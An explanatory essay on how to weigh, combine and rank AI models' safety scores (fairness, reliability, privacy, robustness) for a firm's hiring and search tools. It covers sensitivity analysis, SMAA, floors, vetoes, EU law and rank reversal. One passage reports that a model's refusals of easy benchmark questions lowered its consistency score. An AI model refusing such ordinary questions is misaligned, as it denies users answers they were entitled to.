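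Some evidence suggests that fitting weights to each case doesn't improve results. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to behave safely, scores their behaviour on several dimensions and adds up the scores. In a test on three models, one version had an AI judge generate new weights for every task, and another used the same weights throughout. The fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety and about the same on usefulness. But all the tasks had the same overall aim, and the test measured how the agents behaved after training, not which finished model a buyer should choose. The result suggests that the firm needn't set new weights for each job advert, but it is little help in deciding whether screening and document search should share a set.

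### The firm's two sets of weights

For document search, suppose the firm repeats the swing questions and arrives at the weights in the second row:

| Use | Fairness | Reliability | Privacy | Robustness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant screening | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 67.25 | 73.25 | 74.5 |
| Document search | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 83.75 | 72.5 | 66.25 |

C is best for screening and worst for document search, and A is the reverse. B's overall score hardly changes because its individual scores are so even that the firm's weights make little difference.

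Totals from different rows aren't comparable, because each row gives a point of fairness a different weight. A's 83.75 for document search doesn't mean that A is a safer purchase for that job than C, at 74.5, is for screening. If a firm wanted one model for both jobs and averaged the rows, it would choose A, which averages 75.5, compared with 72.9 for B and 70.4 for C. But the firm's own weights rank A last for screening. Averaging also assumes that the two uses matter equally, which the firm hasn't stated.

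### Sensitivity analysis

Nobody knows their weights to two decimal places, so the firm should check whether a small change would alter the choice. Sensitivity analysis does this by varying one input and recalculating the result. The usual method for a weight is to move it from 0 to 1 while keeping the others in proportion to each other. In screening, reliability, privacy and robustness have weights in the ratio 25 : 20 : 15. If f is the weight on fairness, the totals are

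A = 85.4 − 45.4f
B = 72.1 + 2.9f
C = 67.5 + 17.5f

The first number in each line is the model's total if fairness doesn't count at all. A's total falls steeply as f rises, because its fairness score is much lower than its other scores. Setting the totals equal in pairs shows where the lead changes:

| Weight on fairness | Best model for screening |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.276 | A |
| About 0.276 to 0.314 | B |
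| Above about 0.314 | C |

The firm's weight of 0.40 is well inside the range where C leads. B leads only in a narrow range, so a firm unsure only about the fairness weight would mostly be choosing between A and C.

Varying only one weight can make a choice look more certain than it is. If the firm leaves fairness at 0.40 and moves just over 0.03 from privacy to robustness, B overtakes C. The scores also need checking, because C would lose its lead if its fairness score were about three points too high. An error of that size could easily occur if the testers used a small sample of applications.

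The choice for document search is much less sensitive to the weights. A stays ahead until fairness has a weight of about 0.28, more than five times the firm's figure. If the firm raised the privacy weight instead, out of concern for medical notes, C would overtake A only at about 0.73. The firm can stop arguing about the exact weights for this tool, but for screening it should collect better data or ask its weighting questions again.

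### Sampling the plausible weights

Varying all the weights at once requires a different method, such as stochastic acceptability analysis. In *SMAA*, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) work out which weights would make each option the best, instead of asking decision makers for their weights. An option's acceptability index is the share of all possible weights that put it first. Its central weight vector is the average of the weights that put it first, and represents the preferences of a typical person who would choose it. The method can also handle uncertain scores by drawing them from a probability distribution. An extension, *SMAA-2*, also counts how often each option comes second, third and so on.

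Researchers have tried the method on drugs, whose benefits and side effects are similarly hard to compare. *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, from the European medicines project IMI PROTECT, covers case studies of rimonabant, telithromycin and warfarin. It describes the final results as simple to interpret, but the method as requiring more mathematics and computing.

For the firm's three models, the shares are:

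| Weights considered | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible weights | 52.7% | 13.6% | 33.7% |
| Fairness heaviest, then reliability, privacy and robustness | 0.1% | 11.0% | 88.9% |
| Reliability heaviest and fairness lightest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With no assumptions about the use (first row), A wins slightly more often than not. The second row uses only the order of the firm's screening weights, and the third uses part of the order for document search. People can agree on an order much more easily than on exact numbers. The recruitment manager and the applicants' representative could disagree about the exact weights for document search, but if both put reliability first and fairness last, they would choose A.

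For screening, B's central weights are 0.40 for fairness, 0.25 for reliability, 0.09 for privacy and 0.27 for robustness. The first two are the firm's own weights, so a typical supporter of B agrees with the firm about fairness and reliability, but cares more about robustness than privacy. The firm still has to decide whether it is more worried about leaks of applicants' data or about a tool that fails on unusual CVs.

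Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, applied much the same idea to language models, using results from two published sets of trustworthiness tests, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust. He drew thousands of random sets of weights and counted how often each model won. The models are now several generations old, but the winner clearly depended on the emphasis:

| Emphasis | Winner on TrustLLM | Winner on DecodingTrust |
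|---|---|---|
| Robustness | GPT-4, 94.0% | GPT-4, 81.2% |
| Privacy | Llama 2, 87.7% | Llama 2, 91.5% |
| Fairness | Open Assistant, 74.0% | Llama 2, 94.1% |

The two sets of tests disagree about fairness partly because DecodingTrust's results didn't include Open Assistant. When Steinle put no emphasis on any property, only 5 of the 21 models on TrustLLM ever came first, so a buyer could ignore the other 16 without choosing any weights. But counting only first places underrates good all-round models. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the second-highest average of the 21 but came first in 0.0 per cent of the samples. Steinle acknowledges that his method may penalise models that often come second. Counting lower ranks as well, as SMAA-2 does, would reduce this problem.

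The shares also depend on how the analyst samples the weights. In Steinle's test on TrustLLM, GPT-4 won most often when all six properties had an average weight of one sixth. Raising the average weight on privacy to two sevenths put Llama 2 first with 44.0 per cent, and raising it to two thirds increased Llama 2's share to 99.3 per cent. In the firm's case, C's 88.9 per cent looks more decisive than its lead of 1.25 points, partly because the sampled weights on fairness average 0.52, well above the firm's 0.40. The 88.9 per cent is the share of the weights the analyst considered for which C wins, not the probability that C is the right choice.

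Analysts should also assess different uses separately. *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?* (2026) examines ratings of systems for positioning, navigation and timing, and calculates how often the top-ranked system differs from the most frequent winner. It reports this figure for each scenario because the ranking was unstable in normal operation but nearly stable when someone was blocking the signal. A pooled figure would describe neither situation. Similarly, the firm would learn little from a single acceptability index that covered both screening and document search.

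### Weights chosen to suit a product

If weights are allowed to change with the context, a provider can describe the context in whatever way helps its product. A provider selling a screening tool built on A, which ranks first only if fairness has a low weight, could argue that human review makes unfair rejections less harmful. The resulting ranking would be the same whether that argument was true or just an excuse.

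Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, observe that developers may rank ethical aspects by how difficult or costly they are to implement. A team that has spent a year on accuracy and has no budget left for fairness can easily persuade itself, without acting in bad faith, that accuracy matters more. One approach they review ranks solutions by a weighted score, with weights that are either equal or based on the organisation's priorities. They warn that such weights can be subjective, and recommend that developers justify and document their trade-offs.

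*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a dispute over the price of two biometric border control systems that a vendor offers to airports. The systems are equally accurate, but one is faster, and the vendor charges far more for it because it scores higher on the vendor's own index of "system operational adequacy". The authorities reply that speed makes no difference when passengers are standing in a queue anyway. The vendor has in effect given weight to speed in a use where it has almost no value.

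As a remedy, Ferrario proposes that providers declare and justify their weights, choice of metrics and aggregation rules in a standard format. Providers would include these in the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires for high-risk systems, and use the same rules to monitor a system after its release. Under the Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Declared weights would help an auditor judge whether an update had made the system better or worse overall.

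Suppose an update to C raises its reliability from 60 to 72 and lowers its fairness from 85 to 77. Under the firm's screening weights, the reliability gain adds 3.0 points and the fairness loss subtracts 3.2, so the system has become slightly worse. If the provider could move 0.05 of weight from fairness to reliability after the update, the same change would count as a gain of 0.8. The proposal is conceptual, and Ferrario hasn't tested it on real systems. A provider could still declare self-serving weights at the start, but would have to keep them.

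Fixing the weights before testing goes further, because the provider must choose them before it knows which ones will help. Some schemes already fix minimum scores in advance. In ComplAI, a product owner sets the thresholds before data scientists build the models, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for minimum scores to be set before the test runs. Article 9 of the AI Act requires metrics and thresholds to be defined before testing, but doesn't mention weights.

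The provider has to fix the scales when it fixes the weights. Suppose it registers a weight of 0.40 for fairness, sees the results, and then lowers the bottom of the fairness scale to a far worse level of discrimination. If this halves the gaps between the models' fairness scores, the scores become 70 for A, 87.5 for B and 92.5 for C. A then wins with an overall score of 79.25, against 78.25 for B and 77.5 for C, although the registered weight hasn't changed.

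Committing to weights in advance works less well when the provider already knows its model. A company that has used A for a year doesn't need a formal test to find out that fairness is A's weak point. In that case, the buyer, a regulator or whoever writes the profile for that type of use should set the weights instead. The firm is better placed than a vendor because it can fix its weights before it asks anyone for scores.

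A firm may also have good reasons to change weights after testing. Testers might discover that applicants can manipulate the screening tool far more easily than expected, which would make robustness more important than the firm had assumed. A strict ban on changes would force the firm to ignore this. The firm could instead publish the totals under both the old and new weights, along with the finding that prompted the change, so that anyone who suspects the finding is an excuse can see which model benefited.

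## When strong scores hide weak ones

A firm can choose its weights honestly, fix them in advance and still end up with a model that treats some applicants badly. With equal weights, model A wins despite scoring only 40 on fairness. It trails B by 35 points on fairness but leads by a combined 40 on the other three properties, so the total shows only its 5-point lead.

Besides choosing weights, the firm has to decide whether a high score on one property should still make up for a low score on another at the same rate when the low score is very low. It also has to decide whether some scores are too low for any other score to make up for.

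### From full compensation to none

Economists face the same problem when they sum up a country's income, health and environment in one number. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) sort the rules for combining scores into three classes. Under a fully compensatory rule, a gain elsewhere can offset any shortfall at a fixed rate. Under a partially compensatory rule, the lower a score falls, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further loss. Under a non-compensatory rule, the weakest score caps the total, however high the other scores are.

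One formula, the generalised mean, covers all three. With weights that add up to 1, it is

M = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p).

The number p controls how much compensation the rule allows. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p falls further, M approaches the lowest score. With equal weights, the three models get these totals:

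| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (p = 1) | 73.75 | 72.5 | 71.25 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 70.3 | 72.5 | 69.2 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 66.3 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 40 | 70 | 50 |

B overtakes A once p drops below about 0.6, so even a mild limit on compensation changes the winner. Under the weighted sum, one extra point of reliability always makes up for one lost point of fairness. Under the geometric mean, the number of extra points needed is the reliability score divided by the fairness score. B scores 75 on both, so it would still need one point, but A scores 90 on reliability and 40 on fairness, so it would need 2.25.

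The rule also matters with the firm's own weights. For applicant screening, the geometric mean gives B 73.2, C 72.8 and A 63.0, so C loses the narrow lead it had under the weighted sum. For document search, A still wins easily, 82.7 to B's 72.5, because its low fairness score has a weight of only 0.05.

The geometric mean has a weakness that the sum doesn't. It depends on ratios between scores, which change when the zero of a scale moves. Suppose the firm sets the bottom of all four scales at a much worse level, so that all the gaps between scores halve. A's fairness score rises to 70, and its other scores rise too. The weighted sum with equal weights ranks the models as before, but the geometric mean gives A 86.26 and B 86.24, which puts A first again. A firm that uses the geometric mean needs a good reason for where it sets zero.

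Ranking A and B by their minimum scores ignores the weights, like the highest-risk rule in some existing frameworks, and puts B first for both uses. For document search, A loses only because of its fairness score, which hardly matters there. This ranking also treats 40 on the fairness scale as worse than 50 on the robustness scale, although the two scales measure different kinds of harm.

Some rules that don't trade points between properties still fail to protect against a very low score. The median of A's four scores is 82.5, against 72.5 for B and C, and it would stay at 82.5 if A's fairness fell to zero. Counting how many properties each model wins has the same flaw. A beats B on three properties out of four and draws 2–2 with C, so it comes out ahead however unfair it is. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that a country that is very poor on one indicator can still win most such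 comparisons.

They also tried 17 methods on ten invented countries. Most rankings were similar, and the differences mainly affected countries with uneven scores. The choice of rule may therefore matter little to a firm comparing models with fairly even scores. Here A and C both have uneven scores, so the rule largely decides the result.

### Floors and strict priorities

With a floor fⱼ for each property j, a model passes only if sⱼ ≥ fⱼ for every j, and the weights rank only the models that pass. If every floor is 60, A fails on fairness and C fails on robustness. Only B is left, so the firm's weights make no difference and it wasted the work of eliciting them.

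The level of the floor matters a great deal:

| Floor on every property | Models left | First with equal weights | First with screening weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or lower | A, B, C | A | C |
| Above 40, up to 50 | B, C | B | C |
| Above 50, up to 70 | B | B | B |
| Above 70 | None | None | None |

The floor can differ by property. For screening, the firm could require 60 on fairness and 50 on everything else. B and C would pass, and C would beat B by 74.5 to 73.25 on the firm's weights. For document search, a floor of 75 on privacy alone would leave A and C, and A would win.

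A scheme can enforce a floor by changing any score below the minimum to zero. This works as a veto under the geometric mean, because a single zero makes the total zero. Under a weighted sum, a model with 0 for fairness and 100 for everything else would still average 75 and beat B.

A lexicographic order is stricter still. It ranks the models on the most important property and uses the next one only to break ties. If fairness comes first, C wins, even if its reliability is 5. If reliability comes first, A wins. B can't win under any order, because it isn't the best at anything. Sanderson and colleagues criticise a similar "winner-takes-all" approach, in which developers pick one dominant ethical aspect, because it leaves no room for a balanced trade-off.

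The firm could soften the order by treating small differences as ties. If it ignored differences of up to 10 points, B and C would tie on fairness and B would win on reliability, but with a tolerance of 9 points, C would win. The choice would then depend on the tolerance, which may be harder to defend than a weight.

### Outranking with a veto

ELECTRE, a family of methods from the 1960s, compares options in pairs. For each pair, it tests whether enough criteria support the claim that option a is at least as good as option b, and whether any criterion counts strongly against it. *ELECTRE-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2019) describes a version with three thresholds for each criterion. Let g be the number of points by which a trails b on a property, and let q, t and v be the indifference, preference and veto thresholds.

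- Support is 1 if g is at most q, 0 if g is at least t, and (t − g) / (t − q) in between.
- Opposition, d, is 0 if g is at most t, 1 if g is at least v, and (g − t) / (v − t) in between.

The weighted sum of the support is the concordance, c. The credibility of the claim starts at c. For every property whose opposition, d, is greater than c, the analyst multiplies the credibility by (1 − d) / (1 − c). One property with an opposition of 1 therefore reduces the credibility to zero, regardless of the other properties. If the credibility reaches a chosen cut-off, a outranks b.

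Suppose the firm uses equal weights, thresholds of 5, 15 and 30 points, and a cut-off of 0.6:

| Claim | Credibility without the veto | Credibility with the veto |
|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good as B | 0.75 | 0 |
| A is at least as good as C | 0.625 | 0 |
| B is at least as good as A | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| B is at least as good as C | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| C is at least as good as A | 0.50 | 0 |
| C is at least as good as B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

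Without the veto, A outranks both B and C. With it, B outranks C, and A can't be compared with either. A's 35-point deficit on fairness stops it from outranking B, but B doesn't outrank A either, because A is well ahead on most of the other properties. The method shows that someone at the firm has to decide whether A's strengths justify its unfairness.

A buyer who needs a complete ranking may find this unsatisfactory. Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that the results can also be intransitive, so that option a outranks b and b outranks c, but a doesn't outrank c. Their extension gives each option a range of scores, which can be wide. In their example of five possible hotel sites, the first site's score lies between 33 and 83 out of 100.

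A veto also applies only when one model trails another by a large margin, so if all three models scored 40 on fairness, nothing would trigger it. A regulator who wants to keep such models off the market needs a floor. But a veto can still help a buyer when models pass the floor with very different scores. If one model scored 65 on fairness and another 100, both would pass a floor of 60, and the veto would prevent the first from outranking the second.

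### Trade-offs in European law

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) apply together, so a provider can't make up for poor cybersecurity with excellent accuracy. In that respect they work like the floors in the example, but they are softer because the Act requires an "appropriate" level without setting a number. A provider can weigh one property against another when deciding what is appropriate, and an authority would then have to show that the chosen level was too low.

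The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to minimise all known and foreseeable risks and side effects. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient or user. A scanner that occasionally gives a false alarm may be acceptable if it finds enough tumours that doctors would otherwise miss.

Even when a product's benefits outweigh its risks, the regulation's annex on *General Safety and Performance Requirements* requires those risks to be compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. Certain products without a medical purpose, such as contact lenses that only change eye colour, face a stricter rule. They have no medical benefit to weigh against the risk, so they must present no risk at all, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk.

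Letting a strong score offset a weak one is easier to justify in medicine than in recruitment, because the patient who bears a device's risks usually also gets its benefits. With a screening tool, the employer saves time while the applicant bears the risk of a wrongful rejection. The employer might think faster screening is worth some loss of fairness, but the applicants who lose out get nothing in return.

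High-risk AI in medical devices must comply with both the device rules and the AI Act, according to NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a summary of official EU guidance. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply to products, a diagnostic tool whose benefits clearly outweigh its risks could therefore still fail a requirement on data or human oversight. This overlap may change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I.

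### Harm to individuals and total harm

Adding up can hide harms to individuals as well as low scores on a property. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that thinking in terms of risk shifts attention from individuals to populations. Analysts typically multiply the probability of a harm by its size and compare the result with the benefits to society. This obscures differences between individuals, and "even immense individual harms may get dismissed" if the collective benefit is large enough. She adds that risk analysis has often taken the average adult white man as its standard, which leaves everyone else exposed to rules that ignore their needs. Risk regulation also typically doesn't compensate injured people.

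This objection applies before the firm chooses its weights, because a fairness score can be an average over people. Suppose B's 75 is the average of scores of 90, 90, 90, 90 and 15 for five groups of applicants. B would pass a floor of 60 although it treats one group very badly. To protect that group, the firm would have to apply the floor to each group's score. Even then, a test may include too few members of a small group to measure that group's score reliably.

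The main reply is that refusing all trade-offs can also cause harm. Kaminski herself notes that regulating one risk can increase another that takes its place. For example, suppose the firm's recruiters wrongly reject 100 qualified applicants a year, 20 of them from a minority group. With A, the total would fall to 70, but 40 of them would be from the minority group. A floor that blocked A would leave 30 more people wrongly rejected each year. It would also hold the software to a standard that the recruiters may not meet.

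Whether A would be an improvement depends on whose losses count. Someone who cares only about the total would accept it. Under maximin, which favours whatever is best for the people who are worst off, the doubling of wrongful rejections in the minority group would count heavily against it. Sanderson and colleagues list both views as possible grounds for a trade-off, along with six conditions from medical ethics that any trade-off should meet:

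- there is a stronger justification for the aspect that gets priority
- overriding the other aspect has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose
- no alternative is morally preferable
- the infringement is as small as the purpose allows
- its negative effects are kept to a minimum
- everyone affected is treated impartially

The third condition matters most here. The firm would struggle to justify A while it can use B, which scores 75 on fairness. If the recruiters were the only alternative, the case for A would be stronger, but the firm would still have to limit the damage, for instance by having a person review rejections. The reply is therefore strongest against floors that ignore what a system would replace. Developers can still disagree about the result because the conditions leave a lot to their judgement.

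### Averages over repeated attempts

A score can also be an average over attempts, so that successes make up for failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this averaging hides. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and they form 136 families of four closely related versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each version in a family four times.

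| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16 correct, weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 76.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |

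The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when every answer in a family had to be correct. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. Refusals contributed to this gap, since one refusal is enough to fail a family. Without refusals and a few answers cut off for length, Opus would have scored 67.4 per cent on the stricter measure.

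If its mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97.8 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent because its mistakes were mostly on the same few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. But failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, so most of the failures didn't come from a missing skill. A screening tool with the same weakness could read one CV correctly and misread a similar one with a different layout.

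The more useful measure depends on what happens after a mistake. An applicant the tool wrongly rejects gains nothing from its correct decisions about other people, so consistency matters in screening. For document search, success on at least one attempt may be closer to what the firm needs, as long as employees notice bad results and search again. Each of the top 12 models had at least a 99.3 per cent chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right.

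These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail. Individual people answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, but nobody tested how consistent they were across repeated attempts and variants.

The benchmark covers elementary tasks, not safety, but it publishes results by category, so a reader can compare a model's average with its weakest category. GPT-6.1 Terra ranks eighth overall on all 16 answers and fifth by its weakest category. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 overall (68.9 per cent to 67.6) but lower in its weakest category (47.9 per cent to 55.7), which is vision for both models.

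Scores for single categories are less certain because they rest on fewer questions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these two vision scores run from 34.9 to 60.6 and from 42.0 to 68.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Judging a model by the lowest of several uncertain scores also tends to make it look worse than it is, because the lowest score is often low partly by chance. An evaluation that judges models by their weakest category should therefore include more questions per category than one that judges them by their average.

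### Errors and cliff edges

Floors can turn a small difference in scores into the difference between passing and failing. With a floor of 60, a model that scores 59 on one property and 100 on the other three fails, while one that scores 60 on all four passes. Kaminski worries about similar "cliff effects" between the AI Act's tiers. Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose a fairness test has a standard error of 5 points. A model whose true score is 61 would fail about 42 per cent of the time, and one whose true score is 59 would pass about as often.

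Errors also accumulate when a system has to pass several tests. If a sound system has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 20 tests it is about 36 per cent. If the tests overlap, a system that fails one is more likely to fail others, so the real figure for ten tests is probably between 60 and 95 per cent. For a sound system to have a 95 per cent chance of passing ten independent tests, it would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of passing each one. An assessor could achieve this by lowering the thresholds, but more bad systems would also pass. Larger tests would reduce both kinds of error but cost more.

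Letting providers repeat a failed test creates the opposite problem. An unfair model with a 20 per cent chance of passing a fairness test has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Nearly every model in Kelly and colleagues' study could achieve the one success a provider would then need. Assessors can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and combining all the results.

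Someone also has to justify the threshold. In the firm's case, raising the floor from 50 to 51 eliminates C and selects B, and the test results don't show which number is right. Kaminski warns that experts can make policy decisions while appearing to settle technical questions. She cites regulators who estimated the danger of carcinogens in food from animal studies, using a factor of one hundred to convert the results to people. That factor reflected judgement more than science. A fairness floor of 60 could easily be mistaken for a scientific finding in the same way. The firm could defend the floor better if it were based on something outside the test, such as how fairly the recruiters perform now or how many wrongful rejections would result.

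If a published ranking leaves out every model that fails a floor, a vendor with a poor product may prefer to fail and be left off. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call this strategic failure of the threshold, and note that giving a failing option the minimum score keeps it in the ranking.

The firm could avoid many of these problems by setting floors only where a failure would do harm that no other property can make up for. For screening, it might require 60 on fairness and 50 on reliability, measure fairness separately for each group, and use its weights for everything above those levels. If a sound system passes each test 95 per cent of the time, it would clear both floors about 90 per cent of the time.

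## When adding a model changes the ranking

A firm applies floors and weights to a list of models that can change as vendors release new versions, withdraw old ones and enter tenders late. Under several common scoring methods, adding a fourth model can move B from below C to first place, even if the fourth model is no better than B or C on any property. A firm that prefers C to B would not expect such an addition to change its preference.

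When adding or removing an option changes the order of two others, analysts call it rank reversal. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options should depend only on those two. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviewed 130 articles on the subject, 99 of which dealt with AHP. Researchers have also found reversals in other methods, including ELECTRE, so a firm can't avoid the problem just by choosing a method other than AHP.

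### Belton and Gear's example

The debate began in 1983, when Belton and Gear published a small counterexample to AHP. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, 1998) reproduces its numbers. Three options, X, Y and Z, have scores on three equally weighted criteria. AHP normally derives both the scores and the weights from pairwise comparisons. It then divides each score by the total for its criterion, so that the scores on each criterion add up to 1.

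| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | AHP total | AHP total with a copy of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Y beats X at first. Once someone adds an exact copy of Y, X beats Y, although the original scores and the weights are the same as before. (Triantaphyllou and colleagues describe the copied option as "nonoptimal", but by their own numbers it was the leader.)

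The ranking reverses because each score is divided by its column total. Y leads X by 8 points on criterion 1 and trails by 8 on criterion 2. Both columns add up to 11 at first, so these gaps cancel, and Y wins because of its 1-point lead on criterion 3. Copying Y raises the first total from 11 to 20, but the second only from 11 to 12. The 8-point gap is then worth 8/20 = 0.40 on criterion 1 and 8/12 = 0.67 on criterion 2, which is enough to put X ahead.

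Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score in each column instead. Y then gets 0.70 and X 0.67, with or without the copy, because a copy can't raise the maximum. But a new option can raise it by scoring very high on one criterion. Suppose a fourth option scores 15 on criterion 1 and 1 on the others. It comes third with 0.41, but it lowers Y's score on criterion 1 from 1 to 0.6, so X now beats Y by 0.65 to 0.57. According to Aires and Ferreira, Saaty and Vargas objected in 1984 that the new method could also reverse rankings. Belton and Gear replied a year later that the weights have to change along with the scores. In this case, multiplying the weight on criterion 1 by 15/9 puts Y ahead of X again.

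### Whether a reversal is a mistake

One of Saaty's answers was that copies don't belong on the list. According to Triantaphyllou and Mann in *Some Critical Issues in Making Decisions with Pairwise Comparisons*, he also suggested removing any option that scores within 10 per cent of another. If that rule applies to total scores, it could leave the firm with a single model, because B (73.25) and A (67.25) are both within 10 per cent of C (74.5) on the firm's global scales.

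Saaty also defends some reversals as reasonable. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, borrow an example from Corbin and Marley. A woman in a small town slightly prefers one hat to another. The shop assistant then finds a second hat identical to her favourite, so she buys the one she had liked less, to avoid meeting someone wearing the same hat. Her order of preference has changed, but she hasn't made a mistake.

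An employer could have a similar reason to avoid a popular screening tool. If every firm in an industry used C, an applicant whom C wrongly rejected at one firm might be turned down by every firm. An employer could reasonably choose B because its competitors use C.

The hat example shows that a buyer may care about copies, but the original AHP marks down a duplicated option whether the buyer cares or not. Saaty and his co-authors therefore offer two modes. The distributive mode divides scores by the column total and is meant for choices in which uniqueness matters. The ideal mode scores each option against the best one in the first set and doesn't rescale afterwards, so a better option added later scores more than 1. They reject adding a criterion for the number of copies, because each option's rank would then depend on all the others. The firm could avoid that difficulty by counting how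 many competitors use each model, since that number doesn't depend on which models are on its own shortlist.

In 1990 Dyer argued that AHP could produce arbitrary rankings even without copies. According to Triantaphyllou and Mann, he blamed the assumption that the weights don't depend on the options under consideration. He accepted that AHP might rank options accurately in special cases, but said nobody could guarantee this in advance. He proposed normalising the weights and the scores "with respect to the same range of alternative values" (quoted in Aires and Ferreira). Saaty, and separately Harker and Vargas, doubted whether AHP could be combined with traditional utility theory in this way, and Dyer replied that they had misunderstood him.

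Dyer has the better argument where nobody cares about uniqueness. If a method changes a property's scale but keeps its weight, it changes how that property trades off against the others, even though nobody chose that change. But this doesn't make AHP useless. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals don't in themselves invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations it suits.

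Some kinds of reversal also seem to be rare. In random test problems, Triantaphyllou and Mann replaced a losing option with a worse one and checked whether the winner changed. It changed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, both with the original AHP and with Belton and Gear's version. It never changed when they multiplied the scores instead of adding them, because dividing a whole column by the same number then affects every option equally. But random problems often have a clear winner, and a choice as close as the one between B and C is more likely to be reversed.

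AHP can reverse a ranking even when the list stays the same. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found a case in a NASA manual on the design of a planned space station near the Moon. Astronauts compared 20 capabilities in pairs and marked the more important one in each, and NASA counted each mark as a ratio of 2. Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the weights for six of these capabilities with larger ratios. Trash removal outranks a room table by 0.163 to 0.162 at a ratio of 2, but the table leads by 0.147 to 0.137 at a ratio of 6. The astronauts had said only which capability mattered more, so their answers give no reason to prefer one ratio over the other. If the weights are calculated from the geometric mean of each row of the comparison matrix instead of the eigenvector, the two capabilities tie at every ratio. Mazurek and Calvo prove that this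 method can never produce such a reversal.

### A fourth model on the firm's shortlist

Rankings can also reverse without AHP or a copied model. Suppose the firm rescales each property so that the worst of its three models gets 0 and the best gets 1, and has set its screening weights for these ranges. Privacy's weight of 0.20 is then the value of moving from B's score of 70 to C's 90. This is a sound use of a local scale. C gets 0.600, B 0.522 and A 0.500.

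A vendor now offers model D, which scores 60 on reliability, 40 on fairness, 10 on privacy and 50 on robustness. D is no better than any of the others on any property, so nobody should want it. If the firm rescales the scores to include D and leaves its weights alone, B overtakes C:

| Model | Without D | With D, same weights | With D, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.688 |
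| B | 0.522 | 0.672 | 0.701 |
| C | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| D | – | 0 | 0 |

Adding D changes only the privacy scale, because D matches the lowest existing score on the other three properties. The gap between the best and worst privacy scores has grown from 20 points to 80. B used to be the worst on privacy and got 0. It is now three quarters of the way up the scale, so it gets 0.75. C was already at the top, so its score doesn't change.

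The middle column is wrong because it kept the weights fixed while the scale changed. The weight of 0.20 was for a gain of 20 points, so a gain of 80 points should count four times as much. The firm should multiply each weight by the new range divided by the old one, then divide all the weights by their sum. Here privacy's weight rises to 0.80 before the division and is 0.50 after it, and the order returns to C, B, A. Every gap between two of the original models is now 1/1.6 of what it was, so they keep their original ranking.

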